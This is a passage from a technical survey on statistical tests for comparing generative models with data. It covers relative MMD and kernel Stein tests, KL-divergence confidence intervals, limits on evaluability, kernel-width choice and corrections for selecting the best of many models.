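A narrow kernel detects the points that B wrongly places between the modes. A wide one blurs the gap between the modes, so it mostly measures how many samples lie on each side. *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on the kernel undermines the usual procedure. If the tester first states that Q is closer to the data and then picks the kernel that gives the most power, the search will favour kernels that make Q look closer.

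Their test, AMD, chooses the kernel and the direction together, in two steps on separate data:

1. On the first part of the data, train a kernel that includes a neural network to make the gap between the two models' distances as large as possible, in whichever direction. The sign of the gap shows which model seems closer.
2. On the second part, keep the kernel fixed and test whether that model is significantly closer.

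To limit overfitting in the first step, they also create artificial ties by blending pairs of samples from P and Q, half of each, into two new sets with the same distribution. They then penalise any kernel that measures a difference between the two sets.

In the experiments on AMD, P was real images, Q was generated images, and the reference was a mixture of the two. When the reference contained more generated images, Q was closer to it, and the existing one-sided tests did well. When it contained more real images, P was closer, and those tests did badly because they check only whether Q is closer. AMD detected both cases. When the mixture was equal, it rejected about 5% of the time, as intended. In one setting with CIFAR-10 images, its power rose from 31% with 20 images per sample to 97% with 160.

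With AMD, the tester doesn't choose the kernel, but the result still depends on it. For Model B and the milder Model C, Gaussian kernels produce the largest gap at a width of about 0.9, so a version of AMD limited to those kernels would rank C as closer. Someone who cares mainly about the balance between left and right would reasonably disagree. The experiments also used mixtures of real and generated images as the reference, so they don't show how well AMD ranks two generators against real data.

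### Ties, and shared faults

The last row of the face experiment compared how close P, a generator of smiling faces, and Q, a generator of non-smiling faces, were to an equal mixture of real smiling and non-smiling faces. No method ever concluded that Q was closer. Jitkrittum and colleagues took this to mean that neither model was better, but a one-sided test gives the same result when P is closer. The FIDs suggest that P was closer, since P's was 4.55 points lower on average and never higher than Q's.

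The other rows support the same conclusion. The smiling generator's FID was 15.2 points better than the other generator's when the reference was smiling faces, but only 5.3 points worse when it was non-smiling faces. If both generators had been equally good at their own kind of face, we would expect the gaps to be about equal. A second test with P and Q swapped would have shown whether the difference was significant.

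In the running example, Model A and its mirror image tie exactly in this way. At −3, A's witness function is 0.35, while the mirror image's is −0.35 because it puts too much probability there. The squares are equal at every location, so excess probability in one model counts the same as missing probability in the other, and neither the relative MMD test nor Rel-UME can separate them. If only 30% of the data were on the left, A would be clearly closer, with a squared MMD of 0.10 against 0.56 for the mirror image.

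A relative test can miss faults that both models share. Between Model A and a generator that always outputs 3, the relative MMD test would prefer A, whose squared MMD is 0.288 against 0.582, but A still misses half of the data. A search for the best test locations wouldn't reveal this either, because both models are equally wrong at −3 and the difference between them there is practically zero. A relative test therefore can't replace comparing each model with the data.

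As with equality tests, failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, solve the corresponding problem for a single model by reversing the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the model differs from the data by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. They estimate the rejection threshold either by assuming a normal distribution, which can declare models close too often when the margin is small, or by resampling the data, which controls the error rate but has less power.

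A tester can also set a margin for the difference between two models. Liu and Gandy describe a standard procedure that runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. Suppose the difference in squared MMD is 0.0005, with the standard error of 0.0019 from earlier. The interval runs from −0.0026 to 0.0036, so the tester can call the models equally close to within 0.005, but not to within 0.003. She has to choose the margin before seeing the data and justify it on practical grounds, because any two models would count as equal with a large enough margin.

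## What can be tested when the model's density is known?

The tests in the last two sections compare samples, so they work on any model that can generate examples. If the model's density is also known, the tester can calculate directly how well the model accounts for each real example, often without generating any samples. Kernel Stein tests use the slope of the log-density, and confidence intervals for a difference in KL divergence use the log-density itself.

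### Why the slope needs no normalizing constant

Many models define a density only up to a constant. They give a formula p̃(x) for how probable each x is relative to the others, and the density is P(x) = p̃(x)/Z, where Z is the total of p̃ over every possible x. For high-dimensional data, Z is usually impossible to compute. But log P(x) = log p̃(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every x, so it vanishes when we take the gradient:

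∇ log P(x) = ∇ log p̃(x)

The literature calls this log-density gradient the score, which has nothing to do with the evaluation scores of earlier sections.

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a standard example. It has hidden units h, each equal to 1 or −1, and its density adds up every combination of them:

P(x) = (1/Z) · Σₕ exp(xᵀBh + bᵀx + cᵀh − ½‖x‖²)

The gradient of the log-density is b − x + B tanh(Bᵀx + c), which does not depend on Z. In the running example, the data distribution R is the smallest machine of this kind, with one hidden unit, B = 3 and b = c = 0, so its gradient is −x + 3 tanh(3x). Model C, which has the wrong proportions, is the same machine with c = 1.1.

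### From a slope to a test

In *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) trace the next step to the statistician Charles Stein. Write s(x) for the log-density gradient of P. In one dimension, any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast satisfies

E_P[ s(x) f(x) + f′(x) ] = 0

because the expression in brackets, multiplied by P(x), is the derivative of P(x)f(x), and that derivative integrates to zero over the whole line. For a standard normal distribution, s(x) is −x. Choosing f(x) = x turns the identity into E[1 − x²] = 0, which only restates that the variance is 1.

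If the model is right, averages over real data must satisfy the same identity. With unlimited data, three simple choices of f give these averages for the faulty models:

| f(x) | Model A (one mode missing) | Model B (one wide Gaussian) | Model C (wrong proportions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.016 |
| x | −9 | 0 | −0.005 |
| x³ | −108 | 16.2 | −0.003 |

Model A fails the first check. Model B passes the first two, which depend only on the mean and variance, but fails the third. Model C nearly passes all three.

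The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), which two groups turned into a test in 2016, replaces the hand-picked functions with the largest violation over a whole family of functions, set by a kernel k as in the MMD. That maximum has a closed form, an average over pairs of data points:

KSD² = E[ s(x) s(x′) k + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′ ]

Here x and x′ are independent real examples and k means k(x, x′). The test needs the data, the kernel and the gradient of the model's log density, but no samples from the model. For discrete data such as text, ratios of the model's probabilities at neighbouring values replace the gradient, and Z cancels from those too.

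To get a p-value, the tester can give each data point a random sign, multiply each pair's term by both signs, and recompute the average many times. This wild bootstrap works when the model was fixed before the tester saw the data. If the tester fitted the model's parameters to the same data, the statistic varies differently. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, by Huang and Niu (2025), shows that ignoring this can give the wrong rate of false alarms. Refitting the model to many simulated datasets solves the problem but is slow. The paper's correction needs only one fit, because it estimates how much each data point moved the parameters and adjusts that point's contribution. For a generative model trained on one set of images and tested on another, the uncorrected bootstrap is enough.

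### Modes in the wrong proportions

The data satisfy the identity with their own gradient, ∇ log R(x). Subtracting this identity from the model's version leaves only the gap between the two gradients, δ(x) = ∇ log P(x) − ∇ log R(x). The squared discrepancy is E[δ(x) k(x, x′) δ(x′)]. The Fisher divergence, a simpler related measure, is the mean squared gap, E_R[‖δ(x)‖²].

For the three faulty models, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1:

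| | KL divergence | Mean squared gap | KSD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (one mode missing) | 8.31 | 18 | 5.2 |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

Models B and C have about the same KL divergence, but C's KSD² is about 500 times smaller than B's. KSD depends on the model only through the slope of its log density, which doesn't change when the density is multiplied by a constant. Model C has one fifth of the data's density near −3 and 1.8 times the data's density near 3, but the slope of its log density is almost exactly right in both places. The slopes differ noticeably only in the gap between the modes, where few data points fall.

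With 50 data points, the test would nearly always reject Model B, but it would need roughly 10,000 for an even chance of rejecting Model C. Someone who thought to count the points below zero would need ten to reject C. Four or more of ten points fall below zero only 1.3% of the time under Model C, compared with 83% of the time in real data.

Even with 1% of the probability in the left mode instead of 10%, the mean squared gap is only 0.14. The left mode's share would have to fall to about 15 in a billion for the gap to reach about 8, which is still less than half of Model A's value. A kernel Stein test therefore detects a missing mode but is barely sensitive to one that the model has kept at far too small a weight.

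This does not contradict the theory, which guarantees that the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are equal. Liu and colleagues give a short proof for the Fisher divergence. If the gradients of the two log densities agree everywhere, the ratio of the densities is constant, and the constant must be 1 because both densities integrate to one. The proof needs the density to be positive everywhere so that the same constant applies across the whole space. If the density were zero between the modes, each mode could have its own constant, and the proportions could be anything. Model C is close to that case.

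Statisticians also use the discrepancy in the other direction, to check samples from an approximate method against a known target density. Even a missing mode can go undetected in this check. If the target is R and the samples come from Model A, the mean squared gap in slope over those samples is only about 0.04, because A's samples all lie where its slope closely matches R's.

Adding noise to both the data and the model fills in the space between the modes and makes their proportions detectable. Half the mean squared gap, summed over every amount of added noise from none to infinite, equals the KL divergence. For C, nearly all of the 0.51 nats comes from the noisier levels. A diffusion model learns gradients at many noise levels, so what it learns does depend on the proportions, even though a test on clean data suggests otherwise.

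### Comparing two models by their slopes

Jitkrittum and colleagues also built Rel-FSSD, a version of their Rel-UME test for models with known densities. Like Rel-UME, it compares two models at chosen locations, but it replaces the MMD's witness function with the Stein witness function. At a location v, the Stein witness function is the average over the data of the identity with f(x) = k(x, v). The rest of the procedure is the same, and the computation again grows only in proportion to the sample size.

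One experiment compared Rel-FSSD with Rel-UME and the relative MMD test on restricted Boltzmann machines. The data came from one machine, and P and Q were copies of it with a single entry of the matrix B changed, by 0.3 for Q and by a varying amount for P. When P's entry was off by 0.3 or less, P was at least as close to the data as Q, and all the tests kept false alarms under control. When it was off by 0.35, Q was slightly closer. With 2,000 samples, Rel-UME and the relative MMD test rarely detected this difference, but Rel-FSSD usually did, even with one test location. Rel-FSSD uses the models' density formulas, which contain the altered entry exactly, while the other two tests rely on samples, which reflect it only approximately.

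The experiment changed the parameter B, which shifts and reshapes the modes. Rel-FSSD would have been much less suited to a change in c, which moves probability from one mode to another, if the modes were far apart. In the running example, Rel-FSSD and Rel-UME can reach opposite conclusions at the same location. At −3, Rel-UME favours Model B over Model C, as the last section showed, but Rel-FSSD favours Model C. The squared Stein witness there is 0.011 for Model B and practically zero for Model C, even though Model C produces only a fifth of the samples it should at that location.

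Jitkrittum and colleagues describe Rel-UME as checking probability mass and Rel-FSSD as matching shapes. Their example is similar to Model A and its mirror image, which tie everywhere under Rel-UME. Under Rel-FSSD, A fits better on the right and the mirror image fits better on the left.

### Models with hidden variables

For many models, even the unnormalised density is out of reach. A latent-variable model first draws a hidden variable z, such as the topic of a document, and then draws x given z. To get P(x), one has to add up all the possible values of z. In *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) avoid this with another identity:

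∇ log P(x) = E[ ∇ log P(x | z) ], averaged over the values of z that could have produced x

In the running example, z is the centre of the mode, either −3 or 3. Given z, the gradient is z − x. Averaging over z, weighted by how probable each centre is given x, gives 3 tanh(3x) − x, as before.

For complicated models, Kanagawa and colleagues draw the values of z by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves randomly among possible values and visits each in proportion to its probability. They average the gradients over these draws, use the averages in the kernel Stein formula for each model, and test the difference between the two results.

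One experiment used topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of word lists called topics. The data were documents of 50 words from a vocabulary of 100, with three topics, and most documents drew mainly on one topic. Both candidate models, P and Q, mixed the topics too evenly, and P was worse than Q. The table shows how often each test concluded, at the 0.05 level, that Q was closer to the data.

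| Documents | Relative MMD test | Latent-variable Stein test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 16% |
| 200 | 16% | 54% |
| 300 | 31% | 69% |

Another experiment used 50-dimensional data with ten hidden variables, where the exact gradient was available. The test did as well with the approximate gradient as with the exact one. Kanagawa and colleagues chose faults that made the same model worse under both measures, so these experiments compare the tests' power and don't show how often the two tests would disagree about which model is better.

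The approximation can also bias the test. If the Markov chain explores the hidden variables too slowly, the gradients are systematically wrong, and more data make the test more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Kanagawa and colleagues recommend running the chain as long as the budget allows. They also warn that the false alarm rate can exceed the chosen level when the two models are nearly identical, because the normal approximation used to set the threshold then fails.

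### Confidence intervals for a difference in KL divergence

A model with a normalised density allows a more direct comparison, and one that does register Model C's fault. The KL divergence contains the unknown log R(x), but that term is the same for every model, as the first section noted, so it drops out of a difference:

KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P) = E_R[log R(x) − log Q(x)] − E_R[log R(x) − log P(x)] = E_R[log P(x) − log Q(x)]

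What remains is the average, over real data, of a quantity that the tester can compute for each example. Gao and colleagues build confidence intervals on this. For each of n held-out examples, they compute dᵢ = log P(xᵢ) − log Q(xᵢ), and the interval is

d̄ ± z · √(V/n)

where d̄ is the mean of the dᵢ, V is their variance, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The estimate d̄ is unbiased at any sample size. Positive values favour P, and negative ones favour Q. Gao and colleagues also prove that, among a large family of divergences that compare two densities point by point, only the KL divergence and multiples of it allow this cancellation.

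The KL divergences of models B and C differ by about 0.05 nats. Averaging the difference in their log-densities over held-out points estimates this gap. The difference varies between points with a standard deviation of about 1.3. With 1,000 points, a typical 95% interval for the average runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the data can't separate the models. With 10,000, it runs from 0.02 to 0.07, which shows that B is closer to the data distribution.

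In simulations with ten-dimensional Gaussians and 1,000 data points, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time. Kernel methods based on the MMD and the KSD also gave valid intervals but had less power. Estimating each KL divergence separately and subtracting gave badly wrong intervals.

Gao and colleagues then compared image generators trained on CIFAR-10. The main comparison used one pretrained diffusion model, DDIM, run with 20, 50 or 100 denoising steps. The 90% intervals below compare each model with the 100-step version, in nats per image.

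| Model | FID | Difference in KL divergence | Difference in KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 20 steps | 6.84 | −39.91 to −38.70 | −0.0026 to −0.0015 |
| DDIM, 50 steps | 4.67 | −17.40 to −16.63 | −0.0002 to 0.0002 |
| Variational autoencoder | 175.68 | −8,556 to −8,422 | −0.161 to −0.154 |
| Flow | 83.26 | −147,889 to −118,431 | −0.078 to −0.072 |

The KID interval for 50 against 100 steps includes zero, but the KL interval shows a clear advantage for 100 steps. The advantage is small, since 17 nats is 0.008 bits per dimension over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. The narrow interval shows that the gap isn't due to which test images were used. Likelihood and FID also disagree, because the autoencoder beats the flow by more than 100,000 nats in log-likelihood but has twice the FID (lower is better).

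The interval calculation also treats the densities as exact, but for diffusion models they are approximations. DDIM turns noise into an image by a fixed sequence of steps. To find an image's density, Gao and colleagues run the steps backwards and then use the same calculation as for a flow. The backward run only approximates the inverse, and its error may differ between 50 and 100 steps. In a simulation, they distorted the inverse at random. A distortion of 1% left the coverage of a 90% interval at 89%, but 3% lowered it to 77% and 5% to 46%. More test images would not help, since they would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Gao and colleagues also treat pixel values as continuous, so the caution about narrow density spikes applies here too.

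Language models avoid this problem because they give exact probabilities, so the method takes about as much computation as a likelihood. On Wikipedia passages, the interval for the difference between GPT-2 and a copy with lower-precision weights was −0.002 to 0.008 nats per passage. This rules out any difference larger than about 0.01 nats, so the two are equivalent for most purposes. That is a stronger conclusion than that of Gao and colleagues, who call them indistinguishable.

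### When rare events decide the comparison

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in one sense, no method, including such intervals, can reliably use a finite sample to compare KL divergences.

They call a measure evaluable if some procedure, given enough samples, picks the better of two models with high probability, up to a small error. The sample size may depend on the error and the probability, but the same size must work for every pair of models and every data distribution. In a weaker version, the chosen model may be worse than the other by a constant factor.

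Their counterexample has three possible outcomes, x₀, x₁ and x₂. Models P and Q give x₀ the same probability, which is close to 1. P gives x₂ a small probability η and x₁ a probability of only η·e^(−M), where M is large. Q swaps these two probabilities. The data come from either P or Q, so one model is perfect and the other's KL divergence is about η·M.

Let η be one in a million and M ten million. The wrong model is then off by 10 nats, more than Model A is. A tester with 10,000 data points has a 99% chance of seeing only x₀, and both models give x₀ the same probability. In that case, no procedure can do better than guess. The confidence interval is worse than a guess, because every dᵢ is zero and so is their variance. The interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which would suggest the models are exactly tied.

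More data would solve this case, but for any fixed sample size one can choose a smaller η and a larger M. Allowing a constant factor doesn't help, because one of the two divergences is zero. Ignoring the worst few examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. Aiyer and colleagues prove that a KL divergence that may exclude a fixed share of the data's probability still fails the strict version of the definition, but they leave open whether it satisfies the weaker one.

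Distances built from bounded functions are easier to estimate. Like the MMD, each is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions in a collection. Here the functions take values between 0 and 1, so one rare outcome can change the distance only by about its own probability. If the collection is simple enough, the tester can estimate the distance to any desired accuracy with a sample size that doesn't depend on the models. This also holds for the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, because its functions are bounded and can be rescaled to this range. It generally doesn't hold for the kernel Stein discrepancy, because the model's gradient can grow without limit.

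If the collection contains every yes-or-no question about an example, the distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Estimating it from samples is infeasible in large spaces, but Aiyer and colleagues show that a tester can choose between two models so that the chosen model's distance is at most three times the other's, plus a small error. They prove that no procedure can guarantee a factor below three.

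A standard rule that achieves the factor of three takes the set of points where P has a higher density than Q, measures how often real data fall in it, and chooses the model that gives the set a probability closer to that frequency. For Models B and C, the set where B is denser holds 73% of B's probability and 17% of C's. About 54% of the data fall there, so the rule chooses B. The total variation distances are 0.41 for B and 0.40 for C, so B is slightly worse, but well within the factor of three.

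### Which assumptions let both results hold

The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues fix two models and one data distribution, assume that the log-ratio of the models' densities has finite variance, and show that the interval becomes accurate as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the models, whereas Aiyer and colleagues want one sample size, chosen in advance, that works for all models. In the three-outcome example, the variance is finite, so the interval eventually becomes accurate, but only once the sample is much larger than a million.

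Limiting the log-ratio would satisfy both requirements. For images with whole-number pixel values, this can be done by mixing each model with 1% uniform noise, which raises the negative log-likelihood by at most 0.01 nats per image, as the mixtures in the section on likelihood suggest. No CIFAR-10 image can then have a negative log-likelihood above about 17,040 nats, the length of its 3,072 values stored uncompressed plus 4.6 nats for the mixture, so rare images can no longer contribute without limit.

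With that limit, a kind of image missing from the test set could reverse the 17-nat gap between the two DDIM versions only if it made up at least one image in a thousand. The chance that 10,000 test images would include none of a kind that common is less than 1 in 20,000, so the comparison would be fairly safe against rare events. A guarantee that covers every possible pair of models would take far more test images. The standard bound for averages of bounded quantities would require about two billion to measure a difference to within 1 nat.

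Gao and colleagues didn't impose such a floor, and without one a deficit can become very large. Their flow's deficit is about 133,000 nats per image, or over 60 bits per dimension, while an uncompressed pixel value takes only 8 bits. If they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 900,000 nats, nearly seven times the average. This usually means that a small share of images accounts for most of the total, or that the density calculation broke down on some of them. The flow is probably still worse than the diffusion model, but the size of the gap and the interval around it mean little. For the two DDIM versions, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 23 nats, so no small group of test images could be dominating the result.

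Aiyer and colleagues give another condition under which log-likelihood also ranks models correctly by total variation distance. At least one of the two models must have a density within a small percentage of the data's at every point. Few generative models come close to meeting it. Even Model C, which has the right modes in the right places, has a density that is off by a factor of five on the left. Without the condition, log-likelihood can rank models by total variation in the wrong order, because it penalises a model far more than total variation does for giving a single example almost no probability.

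Before using the KL interval, a tester can check how much of the average comes from the few examples with the largest differences, and can compare the sample size with the frequency of the rarest event that matters. With 10,000 held-out examples, she has at least a 95% chance of seeing a given event that occurs more than three times in 10,000. The interval may contain no information about rarer events.

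## What can make a test's verdict misleading?

A correctly calculated result can mislead for reasons other than rare events. The kernel can be too coarse to detect a model's fault. The statistic can respond strongly to some faults and hardly at all to others. The best-scoring model among many may have come first only by chance, and a model that copies its training data can pass tests that an imperfect model that doesn't copy fails.

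### A kernel of the wrong width

A Gaussian kernel responds mainly to differences at about the scale of its width. The usual width is the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. This works when the data form one cloud, but when they form several clusters, the median mostly reflects the gaps between clusters.

At the median width, the kernel then barely distinguishes points within a cluster, which is why the relative MMD test did poorly on Jitkrittum and colleagues' grid of four clusters. *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison* (Lim, Yamada and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of the same problem in which the MMD tests failed again. Kernel Stein tests with the same median width succeeded because they use the models' density formulas, which describe the shape of each cluster directly.

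Suppose the kernel width is set to the median distance between data points, which is about 3.2 in the running example. Two points one unit apart then have a similarity of 0.95, so the kernel is barely sensitive to detail within a mode. Model B (one wide Gaussian) has a squared MMD of 0.021 at this width, compared with 0.111 at a width of 1. The chance difference between two samples of real data is about the same at both widths, so the test needs roughly five times as many samples to detect B at the median width. A very narrow kernel fails for the opposite reason, because it gives almost every pair of points a similarity near zero.

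One can avoid choosing a width by using the energy distance, which compares average distances instead of similarities:

D² = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Here x and x′ are real examples and y and y′ are generated ones. The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *PTED* (Stone, 2026) provides software that turns it into a permutation test. The distance is still more sensitive to differences at some scales than at others. In the running example it is 2.44 for Model A, 1.56 for Model C and only 0.19 for Model B, because it mostly registers probability on the wrong side. Detecting that Model B differs from the real data takes about four times as many samples with the energy distance as with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. In Stone's comparisons on Gaussians, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the energy test and an MMD test with the median width gave almost identical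 results.

### Choosing a kernel from the data

Trying several kernel widths and reporting the smallest p-value makes false rejections more likely. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, at least one would reject a true null hypothesis 40% of the time. Tests of different widths on the same data tend to agree, so the actual rate is lower, but it is still above 5%. A kernel that includes a neural network makes the problem worse, because a flexible network can find some difference between any two finite samples.

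The standard solution is to split the data:

1. On one part, estimate the squared MMD for each candidate kernel and divide it by its standard deviation. With large samples, the kernel with the highest ratio gives the most power.
2. On the other part, run the test with that kernel only.

Choosing the kernel on one part of the data and running the test on the rest keeps the false-alarm rate correct, because chance patterns that influenced the choice are absent from the test data. The drawback is that the test has less data. Jitkrittum and colleagues, who split their data this way, also added a small constant to the standard deviation so that a kernel isn't chosen only because its estimated variance happens to be near zero.

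Aggregated tests avoid splitting the data by including the search over kernel widths in the statistic. A simple version computes the squared MMD at, say, ten widths, standardises each value by its mean and spread under random relabelling, and keeps the largest. It then shuffles the labels and repeats the whole calculation, including the choice of the largest value, so that every shuffled dataset gets the same ten chances as the real one. This makes the threshold higher than for a single width. If the ten values were independent and normal, the largest would have to exceed 2.57 standard deviations at the 5% level, instead of 1.64.

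Chen's ZID works this way. It combines six numbers and recomputes the combination after each permutation. Using a range of kernels can help a great deal, as it did in the earlier experiment with missing digits.

Repeating the search takes a lot of computing time when it involves training. The New Physics Learning Machine, the classifier test that Cappelli and colleagues used, trains and evaluates on the same data, and calibrating it requires repeating the training on many pairs of samples from the reference distribution. In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) did this 10,000 times for 20-dimensional data, which took about 12 hours, compared with under five minutes for the sliced Wasserstein distance. They also found that two versions of the learned test with different settings were sensitive to different faults, so a calibrated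 test can have the correct false-alarm rate and still be better at finding some faults than others.

### The smallest fault each test detects

Measuring how unevenly a test responds requires data whose true distribution is known. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, observe that fundamental physics is one of the few fields that have samples from a meaningful ground truth and also demand strict statistical standards. Researchers can distort correct data from a simulator by a known amount and see which tests respond.

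Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, distorted a two-dimensional Gaussian in seven ways, four of which are shown in the table. Each number is how far a measure's value lies above its value for undistorted data, divided by the standard deviation of the undistorted value. The Fréchet distance uses the FID formula, corrected for sample-size bias, and the MMD uses a fourth-degree polynomial kernel.

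| Distortion | Fréchet distance | MMD | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | 134 | 3 | 7 |
| Correlation removed | 336 | 19 | 16 |
| First mixture with the same mean and covariance | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Second mixture with the same mean and covariance | 0 | 16 | 44 |

The Fréchet distance was by far the most sensitive to the shift and the lost correlation, but it missed both mixtures, which have the same fault as Model B. The Kernel Inception Distance's cubic kernel was also insensitive to the mixtures. In the running example, changing the kernel's power from three to four raises Model B's squared MMD from 0 to 26,244, because the MMD then also depends on an average that differs between B and the data.

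Kansal and colleagues then distorted simulated jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The Fréchet distance was the most sensitive measure for all seven distortions. The distortion closest to mode dropping removed the tail of the jet mass distribution. By the Fréchet distance on 36 physical features, the distorted jets were 66 standard deviations away from the true data, compared with 6 by the MMD. Two classifiers trained to tell the distorted jets from true ones scored 0.50, the same as guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. They scored 0.99 and 0.92 when the particles' momenta were shifted instead.

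The scoring scale helps explain the classifiers' result. If a model leaves out a share s of the data and is otherwise perfect, even the best possible classifier scores only 0.5 + s/2. A missing 1% would raise the score to 0.505, which rounds to 0.5, the score for random guessing. Kansal and colleagues note that the papers that introduced this measure don't explain how to calculate how much the score varies by chance, so they give no way to tell whether 0.505 would be significant.

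Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, turned this kind of experiment into a standard procedure. They distort a known distribution by an adjustable amount ε and find the smallest ε at which a test, on average, rejects at a chosen level. The table gives results from their 2025 study for a mixture of five Gaussians in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 samples from each distribution and a 5% false-alarm rate. Lower numbers are better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

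| Test | Shift in the means | Weaker correlations | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-by-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.005 | not detected | 0.008 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.193 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.181 |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.435 |
| New Physics Learning Machine | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.037 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions for each feature, then averages the gaps across features. It detected noise nearly five times fainter than the learned test could, and more than 50 times fainter than the MMD could. But it can't detect weakened correlations at any strength, because it checks one feature at a time and the experimenters weakened the correlations by shuffling each feature's values among the data points, which leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged.

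The likelihood-ratio test, which uses both densities and is the best possible test, detected a mean shift of only 0.0002. Even the learned test needed a shift about 12 times as large.

On one of Grossi and colleagues' datasets, which has 90 features of individual particles, the learned test came last of the six for a distortion that raised each value to a power slightly below one. It needed an ε of 0.059, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed 0.017. This contradicts their conclusion that the learned test was always the best or second best. The learned test was also about 400 times slower than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the 20-dimensional mixture. Its results are still the most consistent overall, but someone who relied on it alone would miss some faults that a much faster test finds.

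Sensitivity can also depend on which sample serves as the reference. Using the same trained flow and 10,000 test points, Cappelli and colleagues found a median p-value of about 0.03 when they tested the flow's samples against the true distribution, and about 0.15 when they tested real data against the flow. At the 0.05 level, the typical verdict changed from rejection to no rejection. They explain that a generative model often puts some probability where real data are scarce. Samples from those places are easy to detect when the real distribution is the reference, but real data fit easily within the model's wider range.

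This reverses when a model misses modes. The evidence per test point is roughly the KL divergence from the test sample's distribution to the reference. For Model B, it is 0.94 nats when B's samples are tested against the data and 0.46 nats when the data are tested against B, which agrees with Cappelli and colleagues' result. For Model A, which misses one mode, the corresponding values are 0.69 and 8.31 nats. Missing modes are therefore easier to detect by using the model as the reference and testing real data against it.

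Two more of Stone's experiments show faults that are hard to detect. In one, a sample of 100 points from the correct distribution contained a single extreme outlier, and none of the six methods rejected the sample, however far away the outlier was. A permutation test misses the outlier because every relabelling also puts it in one group or the other, so the shuffled statistics are about as large as the real one. In the other experiment, Stone gradually removed the zeros from a sample of 2,048 handwritten digits. The energy test and the MMD detected the change, but FID did not. This doesn't contradict Chen's finding that FID detects missing classes well, because Stone measured raw pixels and Chen used embeddings.

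### Picking the best of many models

A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest estimated distance to the data is partly choosing it because its estimate happened to be too low. Suppose that five models are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. On average, the lowest estimate is 1.16 too low and the highest is 1.16 too high, a gap of 2.33. A one-sided test between two models becomes significant at the 0.05 level at that same gap. If the developer tests the models with the highest and lowest estimates as though she had chosen the pair in advance, she will find a significant difference nearly half of the time.

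Lim and colleagues offer two corrections. Both take the model with the lowest estimated MMD or kernel Stein discrepancy as the reference and test whether each other model is worse.

RelMulti uses one part of the data to choose the reference model and the rest for the tests, so luck in the choice doesn't bias the results. It tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests. On average, at most 5% of the models it declares worse are actually as good as the reference. As with kernel selection, splitting the data leaves less for testing.

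RelPSI uses all the data for both steps and corrects the p-value instead. The reference had the lowest estimate, so the difference between any other model's estimate and the reference's cannot be negative. RelPSI therefore compares the difference with a normal distribution truncated to exclude the values that the selection rules out. With two models, the distribution is cut off at zero, which doubles the p-value.

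With more models, the correction can be much larger. If three models have estimates of 0, 0.1 and 3, again with independent errors of standard deviation 1, an ordinary test of the third against the first gives a p-value of 0.017. RelPSI would give 0.034 if these were the only two models, but it gives 0.71 with the second model included. The calculation keeps the second model's estimate and the average of the other two fixed, so the first model could have ranked first only if it led the third by at least 2.8. A lead of 3 is therefore unremarkable. RelPSI avoids false claims but loses some power, most of all when two models nearly tie for first place. Lim and colleagues prove that, for two models and large enough samples, it still identifies worse models at least as often as RelMulti.

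They tried both corrections on five candidate imitations of a collection of celebrity photographs, half of which showed people smiling. One candidate was a pair of GANs with the right proportion of smiling faces. The other four were sets of real photographs with a slightly wrong proportion, the same kind of fault as Model C's. Each of the 100 trials used 2,000 images per sample.

| Candidate | Share smiling | RelPSI calls it worse | RelMulti calls it worse | Has the lowest MMD | Has the lowest FID |
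|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Real | 60% | 39% | 18% | 2% | 39% |
| Real | 40% | 28% | 19% | 3% | 3% |
| Real | 51% | 2% | 3% | 52% | 27% |
| Real | 52% | 6% | 0% | 43% | 31% |

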